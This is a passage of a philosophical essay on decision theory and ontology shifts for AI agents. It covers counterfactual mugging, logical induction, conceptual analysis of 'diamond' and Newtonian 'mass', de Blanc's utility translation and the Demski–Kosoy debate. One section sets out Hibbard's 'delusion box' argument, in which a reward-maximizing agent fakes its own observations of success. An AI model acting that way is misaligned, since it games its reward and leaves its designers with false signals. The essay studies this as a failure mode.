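The difference matters to agents that make plans covering several possible outcomes. In Soto's version of a problem called counterfactual mugging, a stranger tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for \$100 and gives you nothing in return. If it lands tails, he works out whether you would have paid after heads, and gives you \$1,000 if you would have. Assume first that he predicts perfectly. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth

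$$0.5 \times (-100) + 0.5 \times 1000 = 450$$

dollars, while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But once you have seen heads, paying only costs you \$100. An agent that conditionalizes and then chooses the best act will refuse, even though it would have been glad to commit beforehand. An updateless agent pays, because it follows the policy that looked best by its original credences. The stranger doesn't have to be perfect. If he predicts correctly with probability $q$ whichever policy you have, paying is worth $500q - 50$ and refusing is worth $500(1-q)$, so paying is better if $q$ is above 0.55.

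Now the stranger uses the parity of the trillionth decimal digit of pi instead of a coin. He asks for \$100 if the digit is odd, and if it is even he pays \$1,000 to anyone who would have paid had it been odd. An agent that hasn't computed the digit gives each parity a credence of 0.5, if it has no reason to think he chose that digit to his own advantage. Committing to pay is again worth \$450. Suppose the agent then computes the digit and finds it is odd. It would be paying for the sake of an outcome in which the digit is even, which happens in no possible world. On the standard account of counterfactuals, "had the digit been even, I would have received \$1,000" is true, but so is "had the digit been even, I would have received nothing".

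The agent proposed in the discussion of Soto's essay updates on its computations but not on its observations, so it pays in the first game and refuses in the second. One good reason for this policy is that the coin really could have landed tails, and many people find it easier to make a sacrifice for a possible world than for an arithmetical impossibility. Another is that an agent's early opinions about mathematics may be very poor, and it could not use what it learned from its calculations if it never let them change its plans. Soto describes this as a trade-off, since learning the digit is useful for other purposes but makes the agent less willing to pay. Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never has to avoid information, because it can learn the digit and still act as its earlier self would have wanted. That seems right for an agent that already has a policy, but a bounded agent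 must do some calculation to find a good one.

Such an agent has to classify each piece of information as empirical or logical. Suppose it learns the digit from a calculator. Under the arrival criterion, this is an observation, so the agent ignores the result and pays the \$100. Under the provability criterion, the result already followed from the agent's axioms, so it updates and refuses. If a die chooses the digit, as in the earlier bet on pi, the agent has to separate the empirical part of what it learns from the logical part. Two agents with the same credences and values could therefore make different choices just because they draw the line in different places.

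### An inductor that already knows the digit

An agent might avoid the problem by choosing its policy before it knows any mathematics. Scott Garrabrant, a co-inventor of logical induction, tried to build such an agent from universal inductors. A universal inductor is roughly a logical inductor that is given no theorems. The agent used the inductor's probabilities to choose a policy, and only then applied the policy to the theorems it learned.

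The attempt failed because a universal inductor can predict the digits of pi without being given the axioms of arithmetic. A fairly short program produces all of pi, while a sequence that matches pi for a billion digits and then differs generally needs a longer one. A powerful universal inductor assigns more probability to simpler sequences, so after seeing enough digits of pi, it expects the rest to be digits of pi too. Garrabrant concluded that he had mistaken uncertainty about which logical theory one is in for uncertainty about the output of computations. The mugging requires an agent that is unsure about a particular digit, and an agent can be unsure which axioms apply to its world without having any doubt about that digit.

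*Doubts about Updatelessness* works out what a sufficiently advanced universal inductor does in a version with smaller stakes. The predictor asks for \$1 if a distant binary digit of pi is 0. If the digit is 1, it gives \$2 to an agent that would have paid. Refusing is worth nothing, and the value of paying depends on how probable the agent thinks 0 and 1 are.

| Credence that the digit is 1 | Expected value of a policy of paying |
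|---|---|
| 0.5 | \$0.50 |
| 0.99 | \$1.97 |
| 0.01 | −\$0.97 |

The inductor is already almost certain of the digit. If the digit is 1, it adopts the policy of paying, since it expects never to be asked for the money. If the digit is 0, it refuses. So it collects \$2 when the digit is 1 and loses nothing when the digit is 0, which looks like the best possible result. If someone asks it to pay because the digit is supposedly 0, but its own calculation gives 1, it can conclude that it is inside the predictor's hypothetical case.

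This works only if the agent still calculates correctly inside that hypothetical. A predictor might also try to change the agent's calculation so that the agent believes the digit is 0. *Doubts about Updatelessness* argues that any way of doing this would be arbitrary. The inductor's prices combine the trades of many programs that calculate pi by different methods, including methods nobody has invented yet and encrypted ones that the predictor can't recognize. To change one digit consistently, the predictor must also change every fact that any method uses to calculate it, and eventually all of mathematics.

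A predictor could change only the calculations it recognizes. Suppose the digit is really 1, and two inductors have both calculated it correctly. The predictor doesn't recognize most of the programs the first inductor uses to calculate pi, but it recognizes and changes most of the second's. In the predictor's hypothetical, the first inductor still believes that the digit is 1 and pays, while the second believes that it is 0 and refuses. The predictor therefore rewards only the first, because the two calculate the same correct answer in different ways. *Doubts about Updatelessness* concludes that the problem has more to do with controlling the computation the predictor runs than with caring about mathematically impossible worlds.

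If so, an agent that faces this kind of predictor may not need the line between observation and computation. Suppose a first bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a second bit matches it 75% of the time. The predictor plays the same \$1 and \$2 game with the second bit, and the agent may look at the first. Always paying is worth \$0.50. Paying only if the first bit is 1 is worth

$$0.5 \times (0.75 \times 2 - 0.25 \times 1) = 0.625$$

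dollars, so the agent should look. But this is true only if the predictor keeps the first bit the same when it imagines the second one coming out differently. The agent should update on everything that the predictor's hypothetical leaves unchanged, whether it observed those facts or computed them.

### What the old model would have recommended

An agent may have reasons to ask which action would have been best under its old model. It may have made a promise while it believed the model, want to know whether a failed plan was sensible, or be trying to translate a goal that it first stated in the old model's terms.

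An agent needs an answer to counterlogicals only if logic refuted its old model. Experiments led physicists to abandon the caloric theory, but an eighteenth-century chemist's calculations with it still give definite answers where the theory was consistent. The agent can use the old equations to calculate what each act would lead to, and choose the act with the best result. If it treats the model as a description of an imaginary substance, much as Dohrn compares water with an imaginary fluid, it avoids the dispute about metaphysically impossible suppositions. It doesn't have to decide whether real heat could have been a fluid, or real water continuous.

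Whether an agent can reason with a refuted model also depends on the model's form. Each hypothesis of a Solomonoff agent is a program, which may produce the wrong output but can't produce two different outputs for the same input. Such an agent can always run a refuted program to see what it would have predicted. A model made of axioms can imply both that an act succeeds and that it fails. If an agent searches such a model for a recommendation, the answer may depend on which derivation it finds first.

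Even then, an agent may not have to solve the general problem of counterlogicals. If it can find and remove the assumption that causes the contradiction, the remaining model may give a single recommendation. In Galileo's case, an Aristotelian who gives up the claim that a light stone holds back a heavy one can predict that the pair falls faster than the heavy stone alone. If he instead keeps that claim and gives up the rule that weight determines speed, he can predict that the pair falls more slowly. Both repairs remove the contradiction, and the old theory doesn't determine which one he should make.

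## Whether an old concept settles what it applies to in a new world model

Suppose the diamond collector has a complete and correct description of the world in terms of nuclei and electrons, which never uses the word "diamond", and unlimited time to think about it. If she can work out from her old concept which of the things described are diamonds, her goal already applies to the new model and she only has to calculate. If she can't, she won't be able to find out what to collect by observation or calculation.

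Philosophers have mostly argued about this using the word "water", but "diamond" is a similar word. *Counter Conceivability Again* (2018) lists it with "water" and "tiger" among Kripke's terms for natural kinds.

### Judging cases without a definition

Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, argue that anyone who has a concept can work out what it applies to, given enough information and reasoning. They were replying to Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker in a debate mainly about whether physics can explain consciousness, but their claim about ordinary concepts doesn't depend on how that debate is settled.

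Their central idea is the application conditional, which has the form "if $E$, then $C$". $E$ is a description of a way the world might turn out to be that doesn't use the concept, and $C$ is a claim about what the concept applies to in that case. Suppose one of the many claims in $E$ is that the clear, hard stones jewellers have always called diamonds are carbon lattices. The collector can then conclude that diamonds are carbon lattices. If $E$ had instead included the claim that the same stones consist of some other substance, Z, she would have concluded that diamonds are Z. She needs experiments to find out which description is true, but she can know both conditionals without them. On this view, once she has the empirical facts, applying the concept takes only reasoning.

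This is compatible with Kripke's claim that if diamonds are carbon, they could not have been Z. Two-dimensional semantics explains why by giving a word two patterns of application. The first, which Chalmers and Jackson call the primary intension, gives what the word picks out in each of the ways our own world might turn out to be. The second starts from what the word picks out in our world and applies it to worlds that might have existed instead. If our stones are carbon, a merely possible world full of Z stones has no diamonds, but if our own stones turn out to be Z, diamonds are Z. An agent that changes its world model is finding out what its own world is like, so it needs the primary intension.

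The collector doesn't need a definition of "diamond" to do any of this. Chalmers and Jackson illustrate the point with an example from Edmund Gettier. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own one, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. So Smith's belief is true and justified, yet most readers immediately judge that it isn't knowledge. Philosophers have never agreed on a definition of knowledge that gives the right answer in all such cases, but they can still judge the cases.

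The description has to be very full. Chalmers and Jackson's version contains all the facts of microphysics, all the facts about what everyone experiences, a statement that nothing else exists, and a marker of the reasoner's own location. The marker is needed because the universe might contain a second planet where jewellers sell Z stones. An ideal reasoner uses all this to work out the composition, behaviour and appearance of large objects, and then decides which of them are diamonds.

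Chalmers and Jackson imagine someone whose supercomputer does the physics and whose virtual-reality equipment shows her how things look, because no human could take in so much information. If they are right that enough information and reasoning settle what a concept applies to, a bounded agent can be logically uncertain about its own goal even when it has all the data, because it may never finish the reasoning.

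They accept that some of our concepts may no longer apply determinately if the world turns out to be very different from what we suppose, and that two people can use one word with different application conditionals. In their example, Le Verrier used "Neptune" for whatever planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, while his wife knew only that it was the object he was looking for.

### Whether the concept is enough

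Block and Stalnaker's *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap* (1999), which Chalmers and Jackson quote at length, denies that a concept and a physical description are enough to settle what the concept applies to. In one example, a woman who doesn't know that water consists of molecules receives a complete theory of physics and a microphysical description of boiling water. She can't deduce that water is boiling, because for all she knows, the liquid in her own lakes is something else. Chalmers and Jackson reply that she lacks only the "you are here" marker, which seems right.

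A harder objection concerns cases that the users of a word didn't expect. People use "water" as if it names a single natural kind, but they might discover that it covers several. Block and Stalnaker doubt that knowing the language is enough to know what to say in every such case. They think people would decide based on things like simplicity and closeness to established usage. Two of their examples are real. Jade turned out to be two different minerals, and people concluded that there are two sorts of jade. Several diseases turned out to cause the symptoms of rheumatism, and the word came to mean the syndrome rather than any of the diseases.

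Block and Stalnaker add that our verdicts about imaginary discoveries draw on theories and methods we have absorbed from science. We can reach these verdicts without making new observations, but they rest partly on past experience, so they aren't a priori.

Chalmers and Jackson argue that experience may have caused someone to have a certain concept, but isn't needed to justify how she applies it. Suppose our verdicts about water rest on a background belief that the world is fairly simple, and someone is given a full description of a messy world. If she can still say what water would be there, the belief can't be what justifies her verdict, because the description contradicts it. If she can't, the belief helps only with descriptions of simple worlds, and she can see from those descriptions that the worlds are simple, so she doesn't need the belief there either.

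The answer works for beliefs about what the world is like. It works less well for what Block and Stalnaker call "epistemic priorities", such as how much simplicity to give up to keep an old usage, because a description of the world doesn't specify which priorities to have. Chalmers and Jackson can treat a person's priorities as part of her concept, but then someone who has never formed the relevant priority has an incomplete concept.

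They more or less accept this. They think our concepts almost certainly contain a good deal of indeterminacy, and that in another, equally rational history "rheumatism" might have come to mean the most common of the diseases. They regard such decisions as mild changes of concept, and as the exception. So even the defenders of application conditionals allow that someone may know all the facts, reason perfectly, and still have to decide how to use a word. (The wider dispute has continued, and Block published another reply to Jackson in 2019.)

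### Isotopes, synthetic stones and fields

Isotopes are a fairly favourable case for Chalmers and Jackson. About 1.1% of natural carbon is carbon-13, so a one-carat diamond contains roughly $10^{20}$ atoms of it. If "diamond" required a single isotope, the collector would never have owned a diamond. So she can infer from her old use of the word that at least some differences in neutron number don't matter.

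A lattice of pure carbon-14 is a less clear case. Half of its atoms turn into nitrogen in about 5,700 years, so she might reasonably exclude it if she valued diamonds partly because they last. Chemists had a similar disagreement when they discovered isotopes in the 1910s. Kasimir Fajans wanted to count isotopes as different elements, while Friedrich Paneth wanted to keep one element for each set of chemically indistinguishable atoms. Both knew the relevant facts and had learned the word "element" in the same profession. Chemists adopted Paneth's view, but it is hard to believe that Fajans had simply reasoned badly about his own concept.

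Arbital compares the carbon-14 question with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once we think of minds as made of parts, we see that chimpanzees have some of them and lack others, and we have to decide how much that matters to us. Redefining "person" in terms of brain regions would settle the question without anyone having considered it. So for an agent with a goal, deciding how to apply a word may also mean deciding what to value.

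A laboratory diamond has the same lattice as a mined one, and a complete description of the world would include both stones' histories. Whether the history affects what counts as a diamond depends on the person's concept. An engineer who has always used "diamond" for the hardest material available for cutting will include the synthetic stone, while someone who has always thought of diamonds as products of the deep Earth may not. Chalmers and Jackson can say of these two what they say of the Le Verriers. But many people have used the word without thinking about where the stones came from, and their concept may not settle whether synthetic stones count. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission removed the word "natural" from its definition of a diamond in 2018, decades after factories began making synthetic ones.

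A physics without particles may be the easiest of the three cases for a human collector, although it looks the most drastic. If the new model contains only quantum fields but still implies facts about the structure and behaviour of large objects, she can identify the regions where the fields behave like a clear, hard solid that burns to carbon dioxide. Chalmers and Jackson doubt that we would call a physics complete if it didn't imply such facts.

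AIXI-atomic, the agent that believes only in classical atoms, couldn't do this even if it had the new model, because a model made of fields contains none of the type-6 objects that its goal counts. Unlike the collector, who can judge new cases without a definition, AIXI-atomic has no grasp of diamonds beyond its precise definition. So Chalmers and Jackson's argument gives no reassurance about an agent whose goal is only a formula.

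### Two successors to Newton's mass

The clearest case of an old concept not settling which of two things it applies to is when the new theory has two quantities where the old one had one. Hartry Field argued in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973) that this happened to "mass" when relativity replaced Newton's physics. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his view, a Newtonian's "mass" partially refers to both quantities but doesn't determinately refer to either.

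An object's rest mass $m_0$ is the mass that someone moving along with it would measure. Its relativistic mass also depends on its speed $v$ relative to whoever is measuring:

$$m_{rel} = \frac{m_0}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. Newtonians believed that an object's mass is the same for every observer, which is true of rest mass but not of relativistic mass. They also believed that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true of relativistic mass but not of rest mass. Nothing they did with scales could have distinguished the two. Even at the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, about 30 kilometres a second, they differ by only five parts in a billion.

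Suppose a Newtonian designer tells an agent to prefer objects with more mass. After learning relativity, the agent has to choose between a 1.2 kg object at rest and an object with a rest mass of 1 kg moving at 0.6 times the speed of light. The moving object's relativistic mass is $1/\sqrt{1 - 0.36} = 1/0.8 = 1.25$ kg.

| Reading of "mass" | 1.2 kg object | 1 kg object | Preferred object |
|---|---|---|---|
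| Rest mass | 1.2 kg | 1 kg | 1.2 kg object |
| Relativistic mass, measured beside the 1.2 kg object | 1.2 kg | 1.25 kg | 1 kg object |
| Relativistic mass, measured beside the 1 kg object | 1.5 kg | 1 kg | 1.2 kg object |

The agent may already know every speed, momentum and energy involved and still be uncertain which object to prefer, so more evidence won't resolve its uncertainty. Deduction won't either, because no quantity in relativity has all the properties that Newtonians attributed to mass, and the agent's old beliefs don't establish which of those properties it should give up. Its uncertainty is therefore neither empirical nor logical.

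As the last row of the table shows, an agent that uses relativistic mass has to say whose measurements count, which might seem to favour rest mass. Rivadulla, in *The Newtonian limit of relativity theory and the rationality of theory change*, also favours rest mass, arguing that special relativity supports the view that mass is a characteristic property of an object. But the historian of physics Max Jammer, whom Rivadulla cites, regarded rest mass as merely a particular case of relativistic mass. Physicists today usually mean rest mass when they say "mass", but they adopted that convention after Einstein, so it can't show what Newtonians meant.

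Thomas Kuhn went further than Field. *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* (Norton, 2017) quotes Kuhn's claim that the physical referents of the Newtonian and Einsteinian concepts "are by no means identical", because Newtonian mass is conserved while Einsteinian mass can turn into energy. If Newton's word refers to neither of the later quantities, the agent's goal applies to nothing in a relativistic world. That seems too strong, because a Newtonian who said that a cannonball has more mass than a musket ball said something true on both of the later readings.

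Field's account preserves such truths. A comparison is true if it holds on every reading, false if it fails on every reading, and otherwise has no determinate truth value. His later paper *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* treats the phrase "heavier than", as people used it before Newton, in the same way. It could have meant having more mass or more weight, which go together almost perfectly on the Earth's surface. A 30 kg rock on the Moon has three times the mass of a 10 kg rock on Earth but only half the weight. There is no fact about which rock is heavier on the old use of the word.

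### One application, several or none

A concept may fix one application in the new model, leave several equally good ones, or fix none.

An old concept probably has only one application in a new world model in most cases. Papineau (1996) argues in *Theory-Dependent Terms* that scientific definitions are imprecise about which assumptions they include, but that this doesn't usually make a term's referent indeterminate. Norton offers an explanation. If coins weigh about 5 grams each and a bag of them weighs 51 grams, we infer that it holds ten coins, not 10.2, because there are no fractional coins. Similarly, a word can keep its referent through large changes of theory if the world contains no other close candidate. "Diamond" kept its referent after the discovery of the nucleus because carbon lattices were still the only plausible candidate for most of the stones people had called diamonds.

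An old concept can have several applications in the new model when two candidates coincide in every case the agent has dealt with but differ in others. The agent's old goal still ranks many of its options. For example, the agent can prefer a 2 kg object to a 1 kg object when both are at rest, because the two readings of the concept agree there. The goal gives no ranking only where the readings disagree.

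An old concept doesn't settle what it applies to in a new world model if none of the candidates is good enough. Suppose someone who believes in a flat Earth wants to stay higher than his rival. He can easily carry this goal over to a round Earth by measuring height as distance from the centre. But if both are in spacecraft far from any planet or star, his concept of height gives him no direction in which to measure it.

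This differs from a concept that determinately applies to nothing. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) gives the example of a goal to locate a sister one doesn't have. The concept of a sister still works here, and it correctly applies to nobody. An agent that wants to own as much phlogiston as possible may be in the same position. If there is no phlogiston, every plan yields none, so the agent's utility function returns zero for all of them, whereas the man in the spacecraft has no utilities to compare.

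Philosophers disagree about how to tell a concept that refers to nothing from one that refers to something unexpected. Hao's *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* describes objections to two theories of reference. If a term refers to whatever fits its users' descriptions, terms in false theories too often refer to nothing. Critics of causal theories, which link a term to whatever caused people to introduce it, object that these make it too easy for a term to refer to something. Nothing fits the chemists' descriptions of phlogiston. But if the word refers to whatever makes things burn, they may have been talking about oxygen, and an agent that hoards phlogiston should start hoarding oxygen.

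### Whether there is a hidden answer

One could object that a concept always has a determinate application, even if we sometimes don't know what it is. In a later paper, Field considers a general argument for this, which he associates with Timothy Williamson. Joe is either rich or not rich. If he is rich, it is a fact that he is rich, and if he isn't, it is a fact that he isn't. So there is a fact about whether Joe is rich, even if someone who knew everything about his finances couldn't tell. By the same reasoning, there is a fact about which quantity Newton's "mass" stood for.

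If that is right, the agent should treat its problem as ordinary uncertainty. Suppose it assigns credence $p$ to "mass" meaning relativistic mass as measured beside the 1.2 kg object, and $1-p$ to it meaning rest mass. The expected mass of the moving object is then $1 + 0.25p$ kilograms, so the agent should choose it if $p$ is above 0.8.

Field replies that this confuses questions whose answers we can't find out with questions that have no answer. Hendrik Lorentz and Einstein agreed that nobody could verify whether two distant events are absolutely simultaneous, but Lorentz thought there was a fact about it anyway and Einstein didn't. Nearly everyone regards this as a real disagreement. Physics may also imply that we can never learn certain details of the inside of a black hole, but it gives us reason to think those details exist and an explanation of why we can't observe them. We have nothing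 comparable for the question of what Newton's word really meant.

Field strengthens the reply with an example from Robert Brandom. Imagine an isolated community of English speakers who invent complex numbers. They call the two square roots of −1 "/" and "\\". We call them $i$ and $-i$. Replacing $i$ with $-i$ everywhere in a mathematical sentence never changes whether it is true. So no fact about how they do mathematics could favour translating "/" as $i$ over translating it as $-i$. Anyone who believes in a hidden correct translation must believe in a fact about meaning that makes no difference to how anybody uses the symbols.

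The symmetrical example shows that at least some indeterminacy isn't ignorance. "Mass" isn't perfectly symmetrical, so a detail of Newton's usage might still favour one reading. But once we accept that some indeterminacy is real, it would be surprising if a slight imbalance in how people had used a word always gave it a precise referent.

Field's reply faces a difficulty. If Williamson's conclusion is false, one of the steps in his argument must be wrong, but each looks plausible. One option is to deny that Joe is either rich or not rich, which means giving up a familiar law of logic.

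The agent has the same practical problem even if Williamson is right. A hidden fact about what "mass" means would make one value of $p$ more accurate than another, but the agent could not find out which by observation or calculation, so it would have to choose the object by choosing $p$.

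## When a goal must be restated

An agent that picks a value of $p$ for "mass" has restated its goal, because its old utility function gave no single answer about the moving object. Agents generally have to do this only when they acquire new concepts, as this one did with relativity. A Bayesian update usually leaves the goal unchanged, and a logical discovery requires at most more computing, though there are exceptions for all three kinds of learning.

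### Exceptions to the simple rule

De Blanc's corridor shows that an ordinary update can be enough to require restating a goal. Suppose the agent gives credence 0.7 to a corridor with four locations and 0.3 to one with five. Its utility function covers only the four-location corridor, where it wants to stand at the right end. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It starts at the left end and moves right three times. In the four-location corridor it would now be at the right end, but it sees that it is at neither end. Conditionalizing on this observation eliminates the four-location corridor, so the agent is certain that it is in a state where its utility function is undefined. It had both hypotheses from the beginning and learned no new concept.

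A proof can also force an agent to restate its goal. Suppose an agent wants as much gold as possible, measured by volume, and thinks of gold as continuous. It assumes that every piece of gold has a volume, that moving a piece doesn't change its volume, and that the volumes of separate pieces add up. Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski proved in 1924 that one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and move them, without stretching any, to form two solid balls of the original size. (The pieces are infinitely intricate sets of points, which nobody could cut out of real gold.) If the ball's volume is $V$, the agent's assumptions imply that $V = 2V$. More computing won't help, because the assumptions already give the same gold two values. Mathematicians avoid the contradiction by assigning volumes only to a restricted class of sets, which includes every shape a goldsmith could make, and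 an agent that adopts this restriction has restated its goal.

A proof that nothing meets a goal has a different effect, because it leaves the goal well defined. Suppose a club wants a fair method of combining its members' rankings of three or more options into a single group ranking. It counts a method as fair if it works for any set of rankings, respects unanimous preferences, compares two options using only how members rank those two, and gives no member total control. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method meets all of these conditions. Every method still has a score under the club's goal, but the score is always zero, so the club will probably want a new goal.

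Awareness growth may also leave a goal unchanged. Suppose a shepherd who wants her sheep to survive the winter hears about bacteria for the first time. She may clean the water trough and move the sick animals, but "this sheep is alive" applies to the same sheep as before.

The outcomes differ because the goals have different domains. For each of four domains, the table shows when a given kind of learning requires an agent to restate its goal.

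| Domain of the goal | Bayesian update | Logical discovery | Awareness growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | No | No | Only if the agent can now make new kinds of observation |
| States of one model | If it favours another model | If it refutes the model or a concept in the goal | Usually |
| States of every hypothesis in the prior | No | If it refutes a concept in the goal | If the new hypothesis is outside the prior |
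| High-level propositions | If it leaves a term with no application, or several | If it refutes a concept in the goal | Often not |

No column has the same entry throughout, so the kind of learning is only a rough guide to whether a goal must be restated. The domain is a better guide, but it isn't sufficient either. An agent whose goal covers the states of one model can update within that model forever without restating the goal. It must restate the goal when its new model contains states to which the old function assigns no value or more than one.

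### Goals about observations

An agent that values only its own observations, as AIXI does, is nearly immune to ontology shifts. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory because people who build an agent usually want it to change something in its surroundings, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, describes how the proxy can fail. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had imagined a "delusion box", a device that an agent can use to replace its observations with any others it likes. Let $P$ be the agent's credence that the box exists. If it uses the box, it can expect a reward of at least $P$, since the box would provide the maximum reward of 1 every time. If it doesn't, and would earn an average of $r$ in a world that contains the box, it can expect at most

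$$rP + (1-P)$$

For $r = 0.8$, using the box is better once $P$ is above 0.83. An agent that explores can become almost certain that the box exists, and it will then use the box to show itself pictures of success.

Hibbard suggests computing utility from the agent's model instead of directly from what it observes. He believes that his dogs are resting in the kitchen, although he can't see or hear them, and he cares about how they are doing there. In his design, the agent finds the most probable model $q$ given its history $h$ of actions and observations. It then averages the utilities of the possible hidden histories $z$ of that model:

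$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h,z)$$

A delusion box would not raise this number, provided the agent's model includes the box and what it does.

But the designer has to write $u_q$ before anyone knows what $q$ will be. If she knows the environment completely, as with chess, she can refer to its states directly. If she knows nothing about it, Hibbard says she can't define such a function. For agents in the physical world, he proposes writing specifications, such as a person's name, description and photographs, which the agent matches to structures in the model it learns. If they match nothing, the agent fails or keeps searching. So a goal about the world has the problem that a goal about observations avoids.

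### De Blanc's translation

De Blanc wanted a systematic way to carry a utility function from an old model $O_0$ to a new one $O_1$. His method works on models with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent performs an action $x$, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities given by a matrix $T^x$ for that action. The agent then receives an observation whose probability depends only on the new state and is given by a matrix $A$.

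The translation is a map $\phi$ that assigns to each new state a probability distribution over the old states. If $U$ is the old utility function, the utility of a new state is the average of $U$ over that distribution. De Blanc wanted $\phi$ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the states' labels. If the models have the same structure, $\phi$ should match their states exactly, and if their structures are nearly the same, it should come close to an exact match.

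He therefore used a second map $\psi$ from the old states to the new ones, and required each model to be good at simulating the other. To predict an action's outcome in the new model, one can translate the current state into the old model, apply the old transition probabilities, and translate the result back. This prediction should be close to the one the new model gives directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and a state and its translation should lead to similar observations.

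To measure closeness, de Blanc used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for distributions $p$ and $q$ is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero if the distributions are the same, and infinite if $q$ rules out something that $p$ allows. For matrices he added up the divergences of the columns. His description of the method amounts to choosing $\phi$ and $\psi$ to minimize

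$$\sum_x \Big[D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi)\Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi)$$

He tested it on the corridor with a hill-climbing program, which starts from random maps and makes small changes as long as they improve the score. The program found several local optima, and the best of ten runs gave this translation:

| New location | Old location it maps to |
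|---|---|
| Left end | Left end |
| Second | Second |
| Third | Second (0.503) or third (0.496) |
| Fourth | Third |
| Right end | Right end |

The translated utility is 1 at the new right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect. The ends were easy to match because the agent can see when it is at one. At the right end of the longer corridor, it is certain to see a right end. If $\phi$ mapped that state to an old interior location, what the agent sees would have probability zero under the old model, and the divergence would be infinite.

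The interior locations all look alike, so three new ones have to be matched to two old ones. This didn't matter for de Blanc's goal, but it would for others. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four old locations, the translation would give the fourth new location a utility of 1, the third about 0.5, and the rest 0. The agent would go to the fourth location, next to the right end. That's one reasonable reading of its goal, but it could also have kept counting from the left and gone to the third. And although 0.503 looks like a credence, there is no fact about whether the new middle location is really the old second one or the old third one.

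De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it was not computationally tractable for large ontologies. It assumes the agent keeps the same sensors and available actions. He left open how to handle continuous models and models whose time steps have different lengths. The method also compares states only by their behavior and does not account for why a programmer cared about them, so if two translations preserve the predictions equally well, it gives no basis for preferring the one the programmer would have chosen.

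### Valuing propositions instead of whole worlds

Abram Demski thinks the problem comes from the domain people usually assume for utility functions. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), he criticizes a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a world is a complete arrangement of basic physical things such as quarks, and a utility function is a computable function that assigns a number to every such world. If someone cares about beauty, her utility function must therefore include a beauty detector that works on quarks. If physicists replace quarks with something else in their theories, her utility function loses its domain.

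Demski prefers a framework that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. It assigns both probabilities and values directly to propositions, such as "there is a diamond in the box". The value of a proposition is how good it would be to learn that it's true. If $A$ and $B$ can't both be true, the value of "$A$ or $B$" must be the average

$$V(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

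The framework doesn't require complete worlds. Its standard axioms even imply that one can always make a proposition more specific. Tables and chairs have the same standing as quarks, because the agent infers all of them from experience.

Suppose a collector gives the value 10 to finding a diamond in a sealed box. She then hears about isotopes, and thinks that a diamond in this box would have a 10% chance of being made of carbon-14. Her old value of 10 remains well defined, but she now needs values for both kinds of diamond. The averaging rule allows any of these sets:

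| Ordinary diamond | Carbon-14 diamond | Some diamond |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 11 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 9.1 |

It rules out 10, 1 and 10 because the average would be wrong. So a goal about propositions can remain defined through awareness growth, but the framework doesn't determine whether she should care about isotopes. The last row also shows that she may reasonably change her value for the old proposition, much as the cinemagoer changed her credence in a thriller when she thought about language.

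Demski's other complaint concerns computability. Suppose an agent gets 10 if it ever pushes a certain button and −10 if it never does. A program that calculates the utility of a complete history has to check each day for a push, so if there isn't one, it searches forever and never returns −10. The agent can still easily calculate an expected utility. Suppose it gives a credence of 0.2 to never pushing, and $0.8 \times 2^{-n}$ to pushing first on day $n$. Its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. After three days without a push, the remaining credences are 0.1 for pushing later and 0.2 for never pushing, which renormalize to 1/3 and 2/3, so its expected utility has fallen to about −3.3.

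Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the mathematical theory of agents, was not persuaded by this example. In a review of Demski's essay, she imagined choosing a program at random and pushing the button on day $n$ if the program halts after $n$ steps. Anyone can simulate this process day by day, but the probability that somebody ever pushes the button is the probability that a random program halts, which no program can compute. She agreed that ontology is a real problem for utility functions but thought that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework offers at best a hint of a solution. A complete solution would have to specify the language of the propositions and how observations change their values.

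### Whether the work of reconciling ontologies ever ends

Kosoy and Demski had already disagreed in the discussion of his essay. Kosoy proposed defining the utility function in a fixed "macroscopic" ontology that the agent has from the start. When the agent learns microscopic physics, it gets a more detailed account of how macroscopic things behave, but its goal is still defined in terms of those things. The shepherd's case fits this proposal because she added bacteria to her model to explain why sheep fall ill.

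Demski doubted that people have one such ontology. He contrasted the ontology of classical economics, in which individuals try to increase their own satisfaction, with a hippie's ontology of good energy, vibrations and people on the same wavelength. Someone might find something valuable in both. Mixing the two hypotheses in some proportion wouldn't reconcile them, because they are mostly about different things. He thought reconciling them would take philosophical work, and he saw no reason to assume it would ever be finished. He compared it to logical induction, which never finishes.

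Kosoy replied that she knew roughly what she valued. If she cares about people, her utility function includes some model of a person, perhaps with a fuzzy boundary, even though nobody could easily write it down. She also thought Demski was combining the question of what preferences an ideal agent can have with the question of what preferences humans have. She thought her framework gave a good first answer to the first question. She described human preferences as only partly coherent and changing over time, and saw no reason why a mathematical theory of rationality should tell us how to reconcile economists with hippies.

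Kosoy's answer seems right for a designed agent. A designer can fix an ontology of sheep or people and refuse to add anything else to the goal. But the designer also has to define the model's boundary well enough to classify whatever the new physics makes possible, and the carbon-14 lattice shows how easy it is to leave a gap. Demski's description fits people better, although their philosophical work may be a series of choices rather than the discovery of an answer.

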